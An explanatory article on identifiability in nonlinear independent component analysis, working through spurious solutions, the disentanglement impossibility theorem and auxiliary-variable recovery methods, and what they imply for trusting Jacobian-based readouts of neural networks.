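# Identifiability of nonlinear independent component analysis, and when a Jacobian-based readout can be trusted

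## The recovery problem and the role of the Jacobian

Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) studies how to recover hidden, independent causes from measurements that mix them in an unknown nonlinear way. It generalises linear ICA, which engineers and neuroscientists use to separate overlapping sounds and electrical signals from the brain. Its central theoretical question is identifiability, which is whether the data and the assumptions together determine the hidden causes or leave several incompatible answers that fit equally well.

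The question matters to anyone who interprets a neural network. A network turns each input into a long list of internal numbers, and researchers often explain those numbers through derivatives, which measure how much one quantity would change if another moved slightly. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives. But if another model with quite different derivatives would have fitted the data just as well, the explanation may describe an accident of training. In their review, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call it futile to interpret the quantities in a model that is not identifiable. That is slightly too strong, since some conclusions hold even when much about the model is ambiguous, but it explains why the theory comes before the interpretation.

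### Two speakers and two microphones

The standard example, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, present it, has two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two speech signals at some instant and x₁ and x₂ for the two recordings. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on the distances between speakers and microphones. In matrix form, the mixing is x = As, where x is the recordings, A the weights and s the voices. Anyone who knew the four weights could solve the two equations for the voices, but the listener has only the recordings. The problem becomes tractable if we assume that the voices are statistically independent, so that the value of one at a given instant carries no information about the other. The recordings are not independent, because each contains both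 voices, so linear ICA looks for a way to recombine them that makes the outputs independent.

A picture shows why this can work. Suppose each voice takes values spread evenly between −√3 and √3, so that the pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square. Hyvärinen and Oja mix them with a matrix whose rows are (2, 3) and (2, 1). The square becomes a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of the matrix, (2, 2) and (3, 1), so a plot of enough recordings would reveal the directions of the columns. This fails with Gaussian (bell-curve) voices, because the cloud of points is then round and looks the same after any rotation, so the rotation can't be recovered from the data. For other distributions, a more general method than finding edges is to look for the least Gaussian combination of the recordings. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its terms are, so this combination tends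 to be a single voice.

A theorem guarantees that linear ICA recovers the components up to order and scale (including sign) if they are independent, the mixing matrix is invertible and at most one component is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the familiar statement to Comon in 1994 and the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s; *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the idea further back, to Reiersøl. One Gaussian component is allowed because there is no second Gaussian component to rotate it with. Scale can't be determined because doubling a voice and halving its column of weights gives the same recordings. Order can't be determined because rearranging the voices along with their columns also leaves the recordings unchanged. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, also allows a constant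 offset in the recordings, so each component is then recovered only up to a shift as well.

Many measurements are not weighted sums. A microphone that saturates on loud sounds already breaks the picture. The general model therefore replaces the matrix with a mixing function f, an unknown map that turns the latent components s (the unobserved variables) into the observations:

x = f(s)

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) makes the usual assumptions that f is smooth and invertible, that there are as many observations as components, and that the components are independent. The learner fits an encoder g, a map from observations to estimated components, y = g(x), and hopes that g undoes f. The learner can test whether the outputs of g are independent, but this doesn't establish that they are the original voices, because when f can be nonlinear,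 perfectly independent outputs can still mix the two speakers.

### Identifiability and its grades

A statistical model is a family of candidate explanations, each of which defines a probability distribution for the data. The model is identifiable if different candidates always define different distributions. If P_θ is the distribution defined by candidate θ, this means that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

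Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate identifiability with coins. For an ordinary coin of unknown bias, the long-run frequency of heads gives the bias, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads when the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same results as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More tosses or a better algorithm cannot distinguish these two cases, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method that fits it. Identifiability also does not guarantee accurate estimates from a small sample. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, point out that it is an asymptotic property, which cannot be attained with finite data.

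Taken literally, the definition is too strict to be of much use here. Linear ICA fails it because the order and scale of the sources remain undetermined. Neural networks also fail it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, note that swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the weights without changing the network's function. Theorists therefore compare functions instead of weights, and require them to agree only up to a specified class of transformations.

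Xi and Bloem-Reddy define that freedom precisely as the set of translations between the latent codes of models that imply the same data distribution. For two such models, a and b, the mixing function f_a maps a latent point z in model a to an observation, and f_b⁻¹ maps that observation to its code in model b, so the translation is f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)). Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that this set is the overlap between the translations that the permitted mixing functions can produce and the maps that carry one permitted latent distribution onto another. In linear ICA, the mixing functions permit any invertible linear map, but requiring independent non-Gaussian components leaves only reordering and rescaling. Reducing the freedom requires narrowing the set of permitted mixing functions, the set of permitted latent distributions, or both.

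Four grades cover most of what follows, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. In the table, π stands for an unknown reordering.

| Remaining freedom | Estimate y in terms of the true s | What it means for the two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | y = h(s) | The outputs jointly hold both voices, but neither output need belong to one speaker |
| One invertible linear map | y = Ms | Each output is a fixed weighted sum of the voices |
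| Componentwise | yᵢ = hᵢ(s_π(i)), each hᵢ invertible | Each output follows one speaker, through an unknown distortion |
| Order and scale only | yᵢ = cᵢs_π(i), each cᵢ nonzero | Each output is one speaker's signal at an unknown volume and sign |

Neither of the two middle rows implies the other. Adding the voices in one output and subtracting them in the other is linear but not componentwise, whereas cubing each voice is componentwise but not linear. Only the maps in the last row are both. Componentwise recovery ranks higher here because interpretation usually requires one output per cause, and it is the guarantee that *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) establishes under restrictions on the mixing function. Linear recovery may well be better for someone who only wants to train a linear classifier on the outputs. It is also easier to improve on, because if the true components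 are independent and at most one is Gaussian, undoing the leftover matrix M is the problem that linear ICA solves.

### Three Jacobians

The Jacobian of a map at a point is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. The Jacobian of the linear mixture x = As is A at every point, while that of a nonlinear map varies from point to point.

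A small example (own calculation) bends the mixture of Hyvärinen and Oja by adding the square of the first voice to the second before mixing:

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3(s₂ + s₁²)

x₂ = 2s₁ + (s₂ + s₁²)

The Jacobian has rows (2 + 6s₁, 3) and (2 + 2s₁, 1). At s = (0, 0) these are (2, 3) and (2, 1), the rows of the original matrix. At s = (1, 0), where the microphone signals are x = (5, 3), they are (8, 3) and (4, 1). The entry 8 is a local rate, so raising s₁ from 1 to 1.01 should raise x₁ by about 0.08. The exact new value of x₁ is 5.0803. The same increase starting from silence would raise x₁ by only about 0.02.

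This matrix is the Jacobian of the mixing function f. Each column describes how one source affects the recordings. The first column, (8, 4), is the effect of speaker one on both microphones. Gresele and colleagues use such columns to define a restriction on f. Nobody can compute the Jacobian from recordings alone, since f and s are both unknown.

The encoder's Jacobian runs the other way, from observations to estimated components, and anyone with a trained encoder can compute it. If the encoder inverts f exactly, its Jacobian is the matrix inverse of the mixing Jacobian. At this point, the encoder's Jacobian has rows (−0.25, 0.75) and (1, −2). Speaker one raises the reading of microphone one at a rate of 8, yet the encoder's estimate of speaker one falls at a rate of 0.25 as that reading rises. The signs differ because the encoder's rate holds microphone two fixed, and microphone one can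 rise alone only if both voices change. Adding one unit of speaker two raises microphone one by 3 and microphone two by 1. Removing a quarter of a unit of speaker one lowers them by 2 and 1, so microphone one rises by 1 and microphone two stays the same. An entry in the encoder's Jacobian is therefore a weight used to unmix the observations and should not be read as a measure of how strongly a speaker affects a microphone.

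People who interpret large networks mostly work with another Jacobian. Let h be a hidden activation, the vector of numbers a network computes at an intermediate layer, and let F stand for all the later layers. The Jacobian of F with respect to h describes how a small change in the activation would change the network's output. The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading language models that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, averages Jacobians of this kind. Its definition includes neither the true components s nor the mixing function f, but the chain rule connects them to the Jacobian of F. The derivative of the network's output with respect to s is the Jacobian of the later layers, times the Jacobian of the earlier layers, times the Jacobian of f. If the earlier layers inverted f, the last two factors would cancel, and the Jacobian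 of the later layers would describe the effect of the true components directly. Otherwise, it describes the effect of whatever coordinates the network has learned.

### What it means to trust a readout

A Jacobian-based readout is any interpretation of a network based on its partial derivatives. Calling a readout trustworthy can mean that the derivative is correct, that every equally good model would give the same readout, or that the readout corresponds to a true latent component. A readout can easily be trustworthy in one of these senses but not in another.

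The derivative can be checked numerically by changing an input slightly, as in the step from 1 to 1.01 above, and comparing the result with the prediction. Software does this kind of calculation reliably, and identifiability theory adds nothing to it.

Agreement between equally good models is harder to get. If the assumptions leave a linear freedom, a second laboratory could train an encoder whose outputs are s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. At the same point as before, the first row of its Jacobian is (0.75, −1.25), while the first laboratory found (−0.25, 0.75), so both signs are reversed. Both laboratories differentiated correctly and their models fit equally well, but the first would report that its first output falls as the signal at microphone one increases, and the second would report that its first output rises.

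Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general test for such cases is task identifiability. A task is identifiable if any two equivalent fits of the model give the same answer to it, so whether a given freedom is tolerable depends on the question. Testing whether an observed variable is independent of a recovered component gives the same result under componentwise freedom, because distorting a variable invertibly neither creates nor destroys dependence. Moving one latent coordinate by a fixed amount and generating the matching observation, a popular way to demonstrate a learned representation, has a much stricter requirement. Equivalent fits give the same result for every coordinate, step size and starting point only if the remaining freedom contains nothing but shifts.

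For a learned component to correspond to a true one, the data must also have been generated in the way the model class assumes. Gresele and colleagues state explicitly that if the true model belongs to the class, any model learned from unlimited data matches it up to the stated freedom. Without that premise, agreement between learned models does not show that they have recovered the true components. For example, two laboratories that both assume two speakers in a room that holds three might converge on the same pair of outputs, though neither output would be any one speaker's voice. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that the linear identifiability of Roeder and colleagues relates one learned representation to another and not to the variables that generated the data. An encoder could also match the true components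 by luck when the model class does not identify them, but no one could tell this from the data.

Identifiability theory offers a proof of agreement within a model class, which holds whether or not the class describes the world. Its results on correspondence depend on a condition about variables that nobody observes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy are wary of claims of correspondence for this reason. They write that to speak of recovering the true factors, one must first take the philosophical position that such factors exist and that the model contains the process that produced the data.

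## Why independence alone does not recover the components

When an encoder can only rescale and add recordings, requiring independent outputs rules out almost every wrong combination, but it rules out very little when the encoder can also transform the recordings nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted, and they showed how to construct families of them. They had already warned in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that these ambiguities are not trivial, unlike the order and scale left undetermined in linear ICA.

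A spurious solution is an encoder whose outputs are independent and fit the data but still mix the true components. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) identify two general ways to construct spurious solutions, both from the 1999 paper. One builds independent outputs directly from the recordings, using a method that Darmois published in 1952. The other mixes the true components without changing their distribution.

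### The Darmois construction

The construction relies on a fact about single variables. A variable's cumulative distribution function gives, for each value, the probability of a reading at or below it. Replacing every reading with its cumulative probability produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution, because 30% of readings have a cumulative probability of at most 0.3, and likewise for any other fraction.

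For two recordings, the first output is the cumulative probability of x₁:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

The second output ranks x₂ only among the cases that share the same value of x₁:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Within each of these groups, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Since this is true for every value of x₁, y₂ is independent of x₁ and therefore of y₁. With more than two recordings, each new output is the rank of one recording among the cases that have the same values for all the earlier recordings.

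The argument assumes nothing about the mixing function except that the recordings have a smooth density. Gresele and colleagues point out that the encoder's outputs are independent even if the sources were not, so finding such an encoder is no evidence that independent causes exist.

A small case (own calculation) shows what the outputs look like. Suppose the levels of two voices are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the microphones record their sum and difference:

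x₁ = s₁ + s₂

x₂ = s₁ − s₂

When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2

y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂)

and similar formulas apply when the sum is larger. The first output tracks the total level and the second tracks speaker one's share of it. Both outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, exactly like the voices, and they are independent of each other, but neither is a voice.

This mixture is linear and the voices are not Gaussian, so linear ICA would separate them from the same recordings. It succeeds because it considers only linear encoders, which excludes the encoder above even though nothing in the data does.

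The derivatives are misleading too. At s = (0.2, 0.6), where the microphones read x = (0.8, −0.4), the true encoder's Jacobian has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The Darmois encoder's has rows (0.80, 0) and (0.31, 0.63). The zero appears only because the construction took microphone one first, and it does not mean that microphone two is irrelevant to the first component. Gresele and colleagues note that the Jacobian of a Darmois encoder always has zeros above its diagonal and that the order of the recordings is arbitrary. If we start with microphone two instead, the first output depends on microphone two alone.

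Since y₁ is x₁ on a different scale, the construction in effect treats a raw recording as one of the hidden causes. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. Hyvärinen and colleagues add in their review that a learner can first combine x₁ and x₂ into a new variable and start the construction from that, so the new variable would also count as a component.

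### Maps that preserve the latent distribution

The second recipe starts from the true components s. Let m be a map that moves individual points but leaves their distribution unchanged, so m(s) has the same distribution as s. An encoder that inverts f and then applies m has outputs with the same distribution as the true components, so the outputs are also independent. If m combines the components, the encoder is spurious. Many maps preserve any given distribution, and if f can be any smooth invertible function, no other constraint rules them out.

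This family includes the Darmois solutions, up to a distortion of each output. Any encoder with independent outputs can be adjusted by stretching each output separately until it has the distribution of one of the true components. Mixing the components with f and then applying the adjusted encoder preserves the distribution of s. Knowing in advance how each voice is distributed therefore doesn't help, because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe, a learner can match the distributions of the original components exactly without recovering the components.

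Non-Gaussian components, which rescue linear ICA, don't help either. They work in the linear case because rotating them makes them dependent, but a nonlinear encoder can turn them into Gaussian variables first. Gresele and colleagues describe the resulting "rotated-Gaussian" map:

1. Replace each component with its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
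3. Rotate the result, which leaves independent standard normals independent.
4. Undo the first two steps, so that each output has its original distribution.

For the two voices with levels between 0 and 1, converting each level to a standard Gaussian value, rotating the pair by 45 degrees and converting back sends s = (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82) (own calculation). The two outputs are equal, even though speaker one was loud and speaker two was at a middling level. Over many samples, the outputs would still be independent and uniform.

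### A twisted Gaussian and its Jacobian

The effect on derivatives is easiest to see in a case where the correct answer is obvious (own calculation). Let s₁ and s₂ be independent standard normals and let x = s, so each microphone already records one voice and the true encoder leaves the recordings alone. A rival encoder rotates each point by an angle θ that grows with the square of its distance r from the origin:

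θ = cr², with c = π/4

y₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

y₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Suppose we take two independent standard normal components and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance r from the origin, such as 45 degrees at r = 1 and 180 degrees at r = 2. The joint density of the components depends only on r, which the rotation doesn't change. All points at the same distance turn by the same angle, so each thin ring rotates in place and areas don't change. The outputs are therefore also independent standard normals. A fixed rotation has the same property, which is the Gaussian problem of linear ICA. But here the angle varies with r, so no single matrix relates the outputs to the true components.

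The Jacobian of the rival encoder has two parts. At s = (1, 0), the 45-degree rotation contributes rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Raising s₁ also increases the distance from the origin and with it the angle, at a rate of 2c, or about 1.57. This adds −1.11 to the first entry of the first column and 1.11 to the second. The true encoder's Jacobian is the identity everywhere, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the rival's changes from point to point:

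| Point s | Rows of the spurious encoder's Jacobian | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.40, −0.71) and (1.82, 0.71) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (−1, 0) and (−6.28, −1) | 1 |

Someone reading the derivatives at (1, 0) would conclude that each component depends on both inputs and that the first component falls as the first input rises. Both conclusions describe the encoder accurately but are wrong about the voices. At the origin, the two encoders have the same Jacobian, so a check there would not reveal the problem. At (2, 0), the first output appears to depend only on microphone one, with the sign reversed. Averaging the Jacobian over all inputs doesn't give the identity either.

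A twist can also be local. If the components are uniform on a square, we can choose a disc inside the square and rotate only the points within it, by an angle that depends on distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. The outputs are still uniform and independent, and the encoder is still exactly right outside the disc. Hyvärinen and Pajunen used rotations of this kind. Buchholz and colleagues therefore class general nonlinear mixing as not even locally identifiable, meaning that the ambiguity remains even if we already know the mixing function near the boundary of the latent range. A Jacobian can therefore be correct for most inputs and wrong for the rest, and we could not tell from unlabelled data where the change happens.

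### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem in the late 2010s, when they were working on what they called disentanglement. They wanted representations in which each factor behind an image, such as an object's position or the lighting, has its own coordinates. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a few latent coordinates and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty keeps the latent coordinates close to a simple distribution. Several variants added penalties meant to make the coordinates independent.

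*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can achieve disentanglement for arbitrary data. Its theorem states that, for two or more independent factors z with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every partial derivative of every output of f is nonzero at almost every point. Changing any one factor therefore changes all the coordinates of f(z).

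Locatello and colleagues' proof follows the rotated-Gaussian construction, using the matrix I − 2vvᵀ in the third step. Here I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 chosen so that no entry of the resulting matrix is zero. With two factors and v = (0.50, 0.87), the matrix has rows (0.50, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.50) (own calculation). This matrix is a reflection, so it preserves independent standard normals just as a rotation does. The other steps act on each coordinate separately and have nonzero slopes, so the Jacobian of the whole map has no zero entries either.

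Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the factors z perfectly. The same images could have come from a model whose factors are f(z), and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors. Both models produce each image with the same probability, so there is no way to determine from the images alone which model is right. The method's representation must therefore be entangled for at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear ICA already had similar results, and they regard the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives as the main novelty.

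They then tested the methods of the time by training more than 12,000 models, combining six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images with known factors. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Models with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than models with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

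They also could not find a reliable way to choose a good model without labels. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. Settings that worked well on one data set matched or beat a randomly selected model on another only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of disentanglement.

These experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't demonstrate it. The theorem compares models that fit the distribution perfectly, while a trained network may score badly because training went poorly. Some of the representations also didn't have independent components. Researchers usually take the average output of the encoder as the representation, and for most of the methods its coordinates became more correlated as the penalty grew stronger, so those models hadn't found components that were independent but wrong. The failure to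 select good models without labels is closer to what the theorem predicts, since a criterion that depends only on fit can't separate two models that fit equally well.

The theorem also leaves open whether disentanglement is possible for the data people care about. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem ignores any structure that real processes may have, and that a model may naturally favour the right solution. Buchholz and colleagues note that VAEs often recover meaningful factors, and cite evidence that training pushes the columns of the mixing Jacobian towards being perpendicular. Researchers therefore later tried to state the helpful assumptions explicitly and prove what follows from them.

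### Why more data or a larger network does not help

As with the simulated coin, more data can't separate models that imply the same distribution. In the twisted-Gaussian example, the true and spurious models both assign a probability density of about 0.097 at x = (1, 0) (own calculation). Their densities also match at every other point, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on any dataset, however large, including held-out data.

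Locatello and colleagues point out that with unlimited labelled data, even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples converges on the right answer. Unlimited unlabelled data, however, determine only the distribution of the observations, which many incompatible sets of components can produce.

A larger network helps if a small one can't represent the true encoder. But it can also represent more spurious encoders, so extra capacity tends to increase the number of solutions that fit perfectly. For example, a linear network can't produce the twist, but a sufficiently flexible one can approximate it as closely as we like.

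Training that favours simpler encoders recovers the true components only if the true mixing was simple, and we cannot tell from the distribution of the recordings whether it was. In the twisted-Gaussian example, the recordings are independent standard normals whether the true mixing function left the voices unchanged or rotated each point by −cr². The simplest encoder leaves the recordings unchanged in both cases, so it recovers the voices in the first case but gives a spurious solution in the second. This is why Locatello and colleagues ask for assumptions about the model, which select a particular solution, and also for assumptions about the data, which ensure that this solution is correct.

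The counterexamples assume that the samples have no informative order or labels and that the mixing function is unrestricted. A proof of recovery must therefore drop at least one of these assumptions, either by using information such as time or class labels or by restricting how the components can mix.

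## Recovery from time, labels and interventions

Recordings often come with extra information, such as the time of day, a class label or the action a robot has just taken. An auxiliary variable u is an observed quantity of this kind that changes the distribution of the latent components. It helps recover the components because an encoder's outputs must be independent for every value of u, and most encoders that mix the components produce dependent outputs for at least one value.

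The twisted Gaussian from the previous section shows how a change over time can expose a spurious encoder (own calculation). The encoder goes undetected only because the cloud of points is round. Suppose speaker one becomes louder halfway through the recording, and the variance of s₁ rises from 1 to 4. The cloud then stretches into an ellipse, which the twist bends into a spiral. Independent outputs y₁ and y₂ would have a joint density p that satisfies p(1, 2) · p(0, 0) = p(1, 0) · p(0, 2). The two sides are equal in the first half of the recording, but in the second half the left side is about 4.5 times the right. The true encoder's outputs satisfy the equation in both halves.

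Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, state the assumption in a general form:

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

Here qᵢ is the log-density of component i at a given value of u. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes this as replacing unconditional independence with conditional independence given u. For example, if two speakers both talk louder in the afternoon, their volumes are correlated over the whole day but may be independent within any given hour.

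The auxiliary variable u must also contain information that the recordings x don't. Suppose microphone one records x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and we use x₁ as u. Then s₁ = u − s₂, so given u, each voice determines the other. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner point out that if a u computed from x made the model identifiable, this would contradict the Darmois construction.

### Four training methods

Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning in 2016 for nonstationary series, whose component distributions change over time. The user cuts the series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment a single observation x came from. The segments differ only in how the components are distributed, so the last hidden layer has to represent those differences. The proof assumes that the components' densities belong to an exponential family, so the part of each log-density that depends on both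 the component and the segment is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the component, called sufficient statistics, with weights that depend on the segment. For a Gaussian voice with mean zero and changing volume, the only sufficient statistic is s². The proof also requires the weights to vary in enough different ways across segments.

Time-contrastive learning then recovers the sufficient statistics up to an unknown linear map. Roeder and colleagues found a similar indeterminacy in ordinary classifiers. Linear ICA can often remove the linear map, but it can't restore the sign of a voice signal if the network has learned only its square. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner therefore compared absolute values when they tested their own method on data of this type.

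Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka published in 2017, is for stationary series, in which the distribution stays the same but each value depends on the previous one. A network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. The previous observation serves as u. The method achieves componentwise recovery, even if the components all have the same distribution, provided that each component depends only on its own past and that this dependence is strong and, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough. Gaussian components are harder to recover because they must differ in their autocorrelations, meaning how strongly each correlates with its own past.

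Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner combined both ideas in a general contrastive framework that accepts any suitable u, including a class label or an experimental condition. A classifier learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which the values of u have been shuffled. Its output has a restricted form:

r(x, u) = ψ₁(g₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(gₙ(x), u)

Each learned function ψᵢ combines u with only one output of the encoder g. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, r converges to log p(x | u) − log p(x), so the encoder must find outputs whose relation to u separates into one term per output. The theorem also requires smooth densities, an invertible encoder and a sufficiently varied effect of u. The remaining ambiguity is a separate transformation of each component. In simulations with five components and 65,536 data points, the method performed about as well as time-contrastive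 learning, although training did not force the encoder to be invertible.

The fourth method, the identifiable variational autoencoder (VAE), comes from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019). It replaces the VAE's prior, a fixed distribution over the latent components, with one that depends on u. The model learns the mixing function, the prior and an encoder together from pairs (x, u) by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of x given u. It allows additive noise and more measurements than latent components. The noise-free mixing function must map different latent points to different observations, and the prior must make the components independent given u, with densities from an exponential family.

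If there is no noise and each component has one sufficient statistic, the remaining freedom is

(T₁*(s₁), …, Tₙ*(sₙ)) = A (T₁(y₁), …, Tₙ(yₙ))

where T* and T are the true and learned statistics and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Khemakhem and colleagues explain that A often reduces to a reordering if we exclude families in which, roughly, only the mean changes. An advantage over the contrastive methods is that the trained model can generate new data, and its likelihood bound gives a way to compare models.

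### Why enough variation forces componentwise recovery

The proof by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner starts from the trained classifier. The same argument is easier to follow if we compare two models that fit the data equally well. One has the true components s, and the other has an encoder g whose outputs y are also conditionally independent given u, with log-densities rᵢ. Let v be the map from the outputs to the true components, so s = v(y).

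1. Write the log-density of a recording under both models. Changing from components to recordings adds the log of a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume:

   log p(x | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u) + log |det J_f⁻¹(x)|

   log p(x | u) = Σᵢ rᵢ(yᵢ, u) + log |det J_g(x)|

2. Choose a reference value u₀ and subtract each equation at u₀ from the same equation at u. The determinants depend on x but not on u, so they cancel. Both models describe the same data, so the two results are equal:

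   Σᵢ [qᵢ(sᵢ, u) − qᵢ(sᵢ, u₀)] = Σᵢ [rᵢ(yᵢ, u) − rᵢ(yᵢ, u₀)]

3. Replace s with v(y) and differentiate with respect to two different outputs, yⱼ and yₖ. Each term on the right contains only one output, so the right side becomes zero. Write Δqᵢ′ and Δqᵢ″ for the differences between u and u₀ in the first and second derivatives of qᵢ with respect to sᵢ. The left side gives

   Σᵢ [Δqᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + Δqᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = 0

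4. Treat the n products and the n second derivatives of v as 2n unknowns. They don't depend on u, so every additional value of u supplies another linear equation in the same unknowns. If 2n of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero.

5. The products are then zero for every pair of outputs, so no vᵢ can depend on two outputs at once. Each row of the Jacobian of v therefore has at most one nonzero entry. It has exactly one, because v is invertible and a row of zeros would make the Jacobian singular. This entry cannot move to another column as y changes, since the Jacobian would have to be singular at some point along the way. Each true component is therefore an invertible function of a single output.

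Step 4 uses the sufficient-variability condition. At every point s, there must be 2n + 1 values of u, one of them a reference, for which the 2n vectors of differences from the reference (Δq₁′, …, Δqₙ′, Δq₁″, …, Δqₙ″) are linearly independent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this the only assumption of their theorem that isn't weak or natural. Two components need at least five values of u and ten components need at least 21, so a yes-or-no label is never enough for this theorem.

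### Two speakers with and without enough variation

Suppose two voices are Gaussian and independent within each of five time segments. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the first derivative of the log-density is −(s − μ)/σ² and the second is −1/σ². The table lists a set of segments that satisfies the condition (own calculation).

| Segment | Speaker one: mean, variance | Speaker two: mean, variance | (Δq₁′, Δq₂′, Δq₁″, Δq₂″) |
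|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | none |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0, ½ | 0, 1 | (−s₁, 0, −1, 0) |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, ½ | (0, −s₂, 0, −1) |

The four vectors are linearly independent for every s₁ and s₂. In the equation from step 3, segments 1 and 2 force the second derivatives of v₁ and v₂ to be zero. Segment 3 then forces (∂v₁/∂y₁)(∂v₁/∂y₂) = 0, and segment 4 forces (∂v₂/∂y₁)(∂v₂/∂y₂) = 0, so neither voice can be a mixture of the two outputs.

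Now suppose that only the means change and both variances stay at 1. Every difference vector has the form (Δμ₁, Δμ₂, 0, 0), so at most two are linearly independent however many segments we add. Rotating the two voices by 45 degrees gives a spurious solution, with outputs proportional to s₁ − s₂ and s₁ + s₂. The outputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in every segment, so adding more segments would not reveal the error.

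The components must also respond to u in different ways. Large changes in both mean and variance don't help if they affect both speakers equally. If someone turns a common volume control, the two voices have the same mean and variance in each segment, and the same rotation again gives independent outputs.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that their condition excludes Gaussian families with changing mean and variance as too simple, but the table gives a counterexample. This counterexample also passes their general test, which requires that the pairs of first and second derivatives, one pair for each sufficient statistic, are not all proportional. For the statistics s and s², the pairs are (1, 0) and (2s, 2), which are never proportional.

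The condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. If two Gaussian voices have mean zero and only their variances change, at most two difference vectors are linearly independent, so the condition fails. But the 45-degree rotation no longer gives independent outputs, because their covariance is (σ₁² − σ₂²)/2, which is nonzero whenever the variances differ (own calculation). This agrees with Khemakhem and colleagues' observation that the problematic families are mainly those in which only the mean changes.

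### What finite samples cost

These theorems assume unlimited data and a network that can represent the ideal classifier exactly. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, dropped both assumptions for the general contrastive framework. They bounded the average squared size of the second derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ, which are half of the unknowns in step 4. Leaving out some constants, the bound is proportional to

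(1/σ²) · √(R + ν + α√(ln(1/δ)/N))

Here N is the number of samples, R measures the complexity of the network, α limits the size of the classifier's output, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term ν is the error of the best classifier the network could represent, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of difference vectors, which is close to zero when the vectors are nearly linearly dependent.

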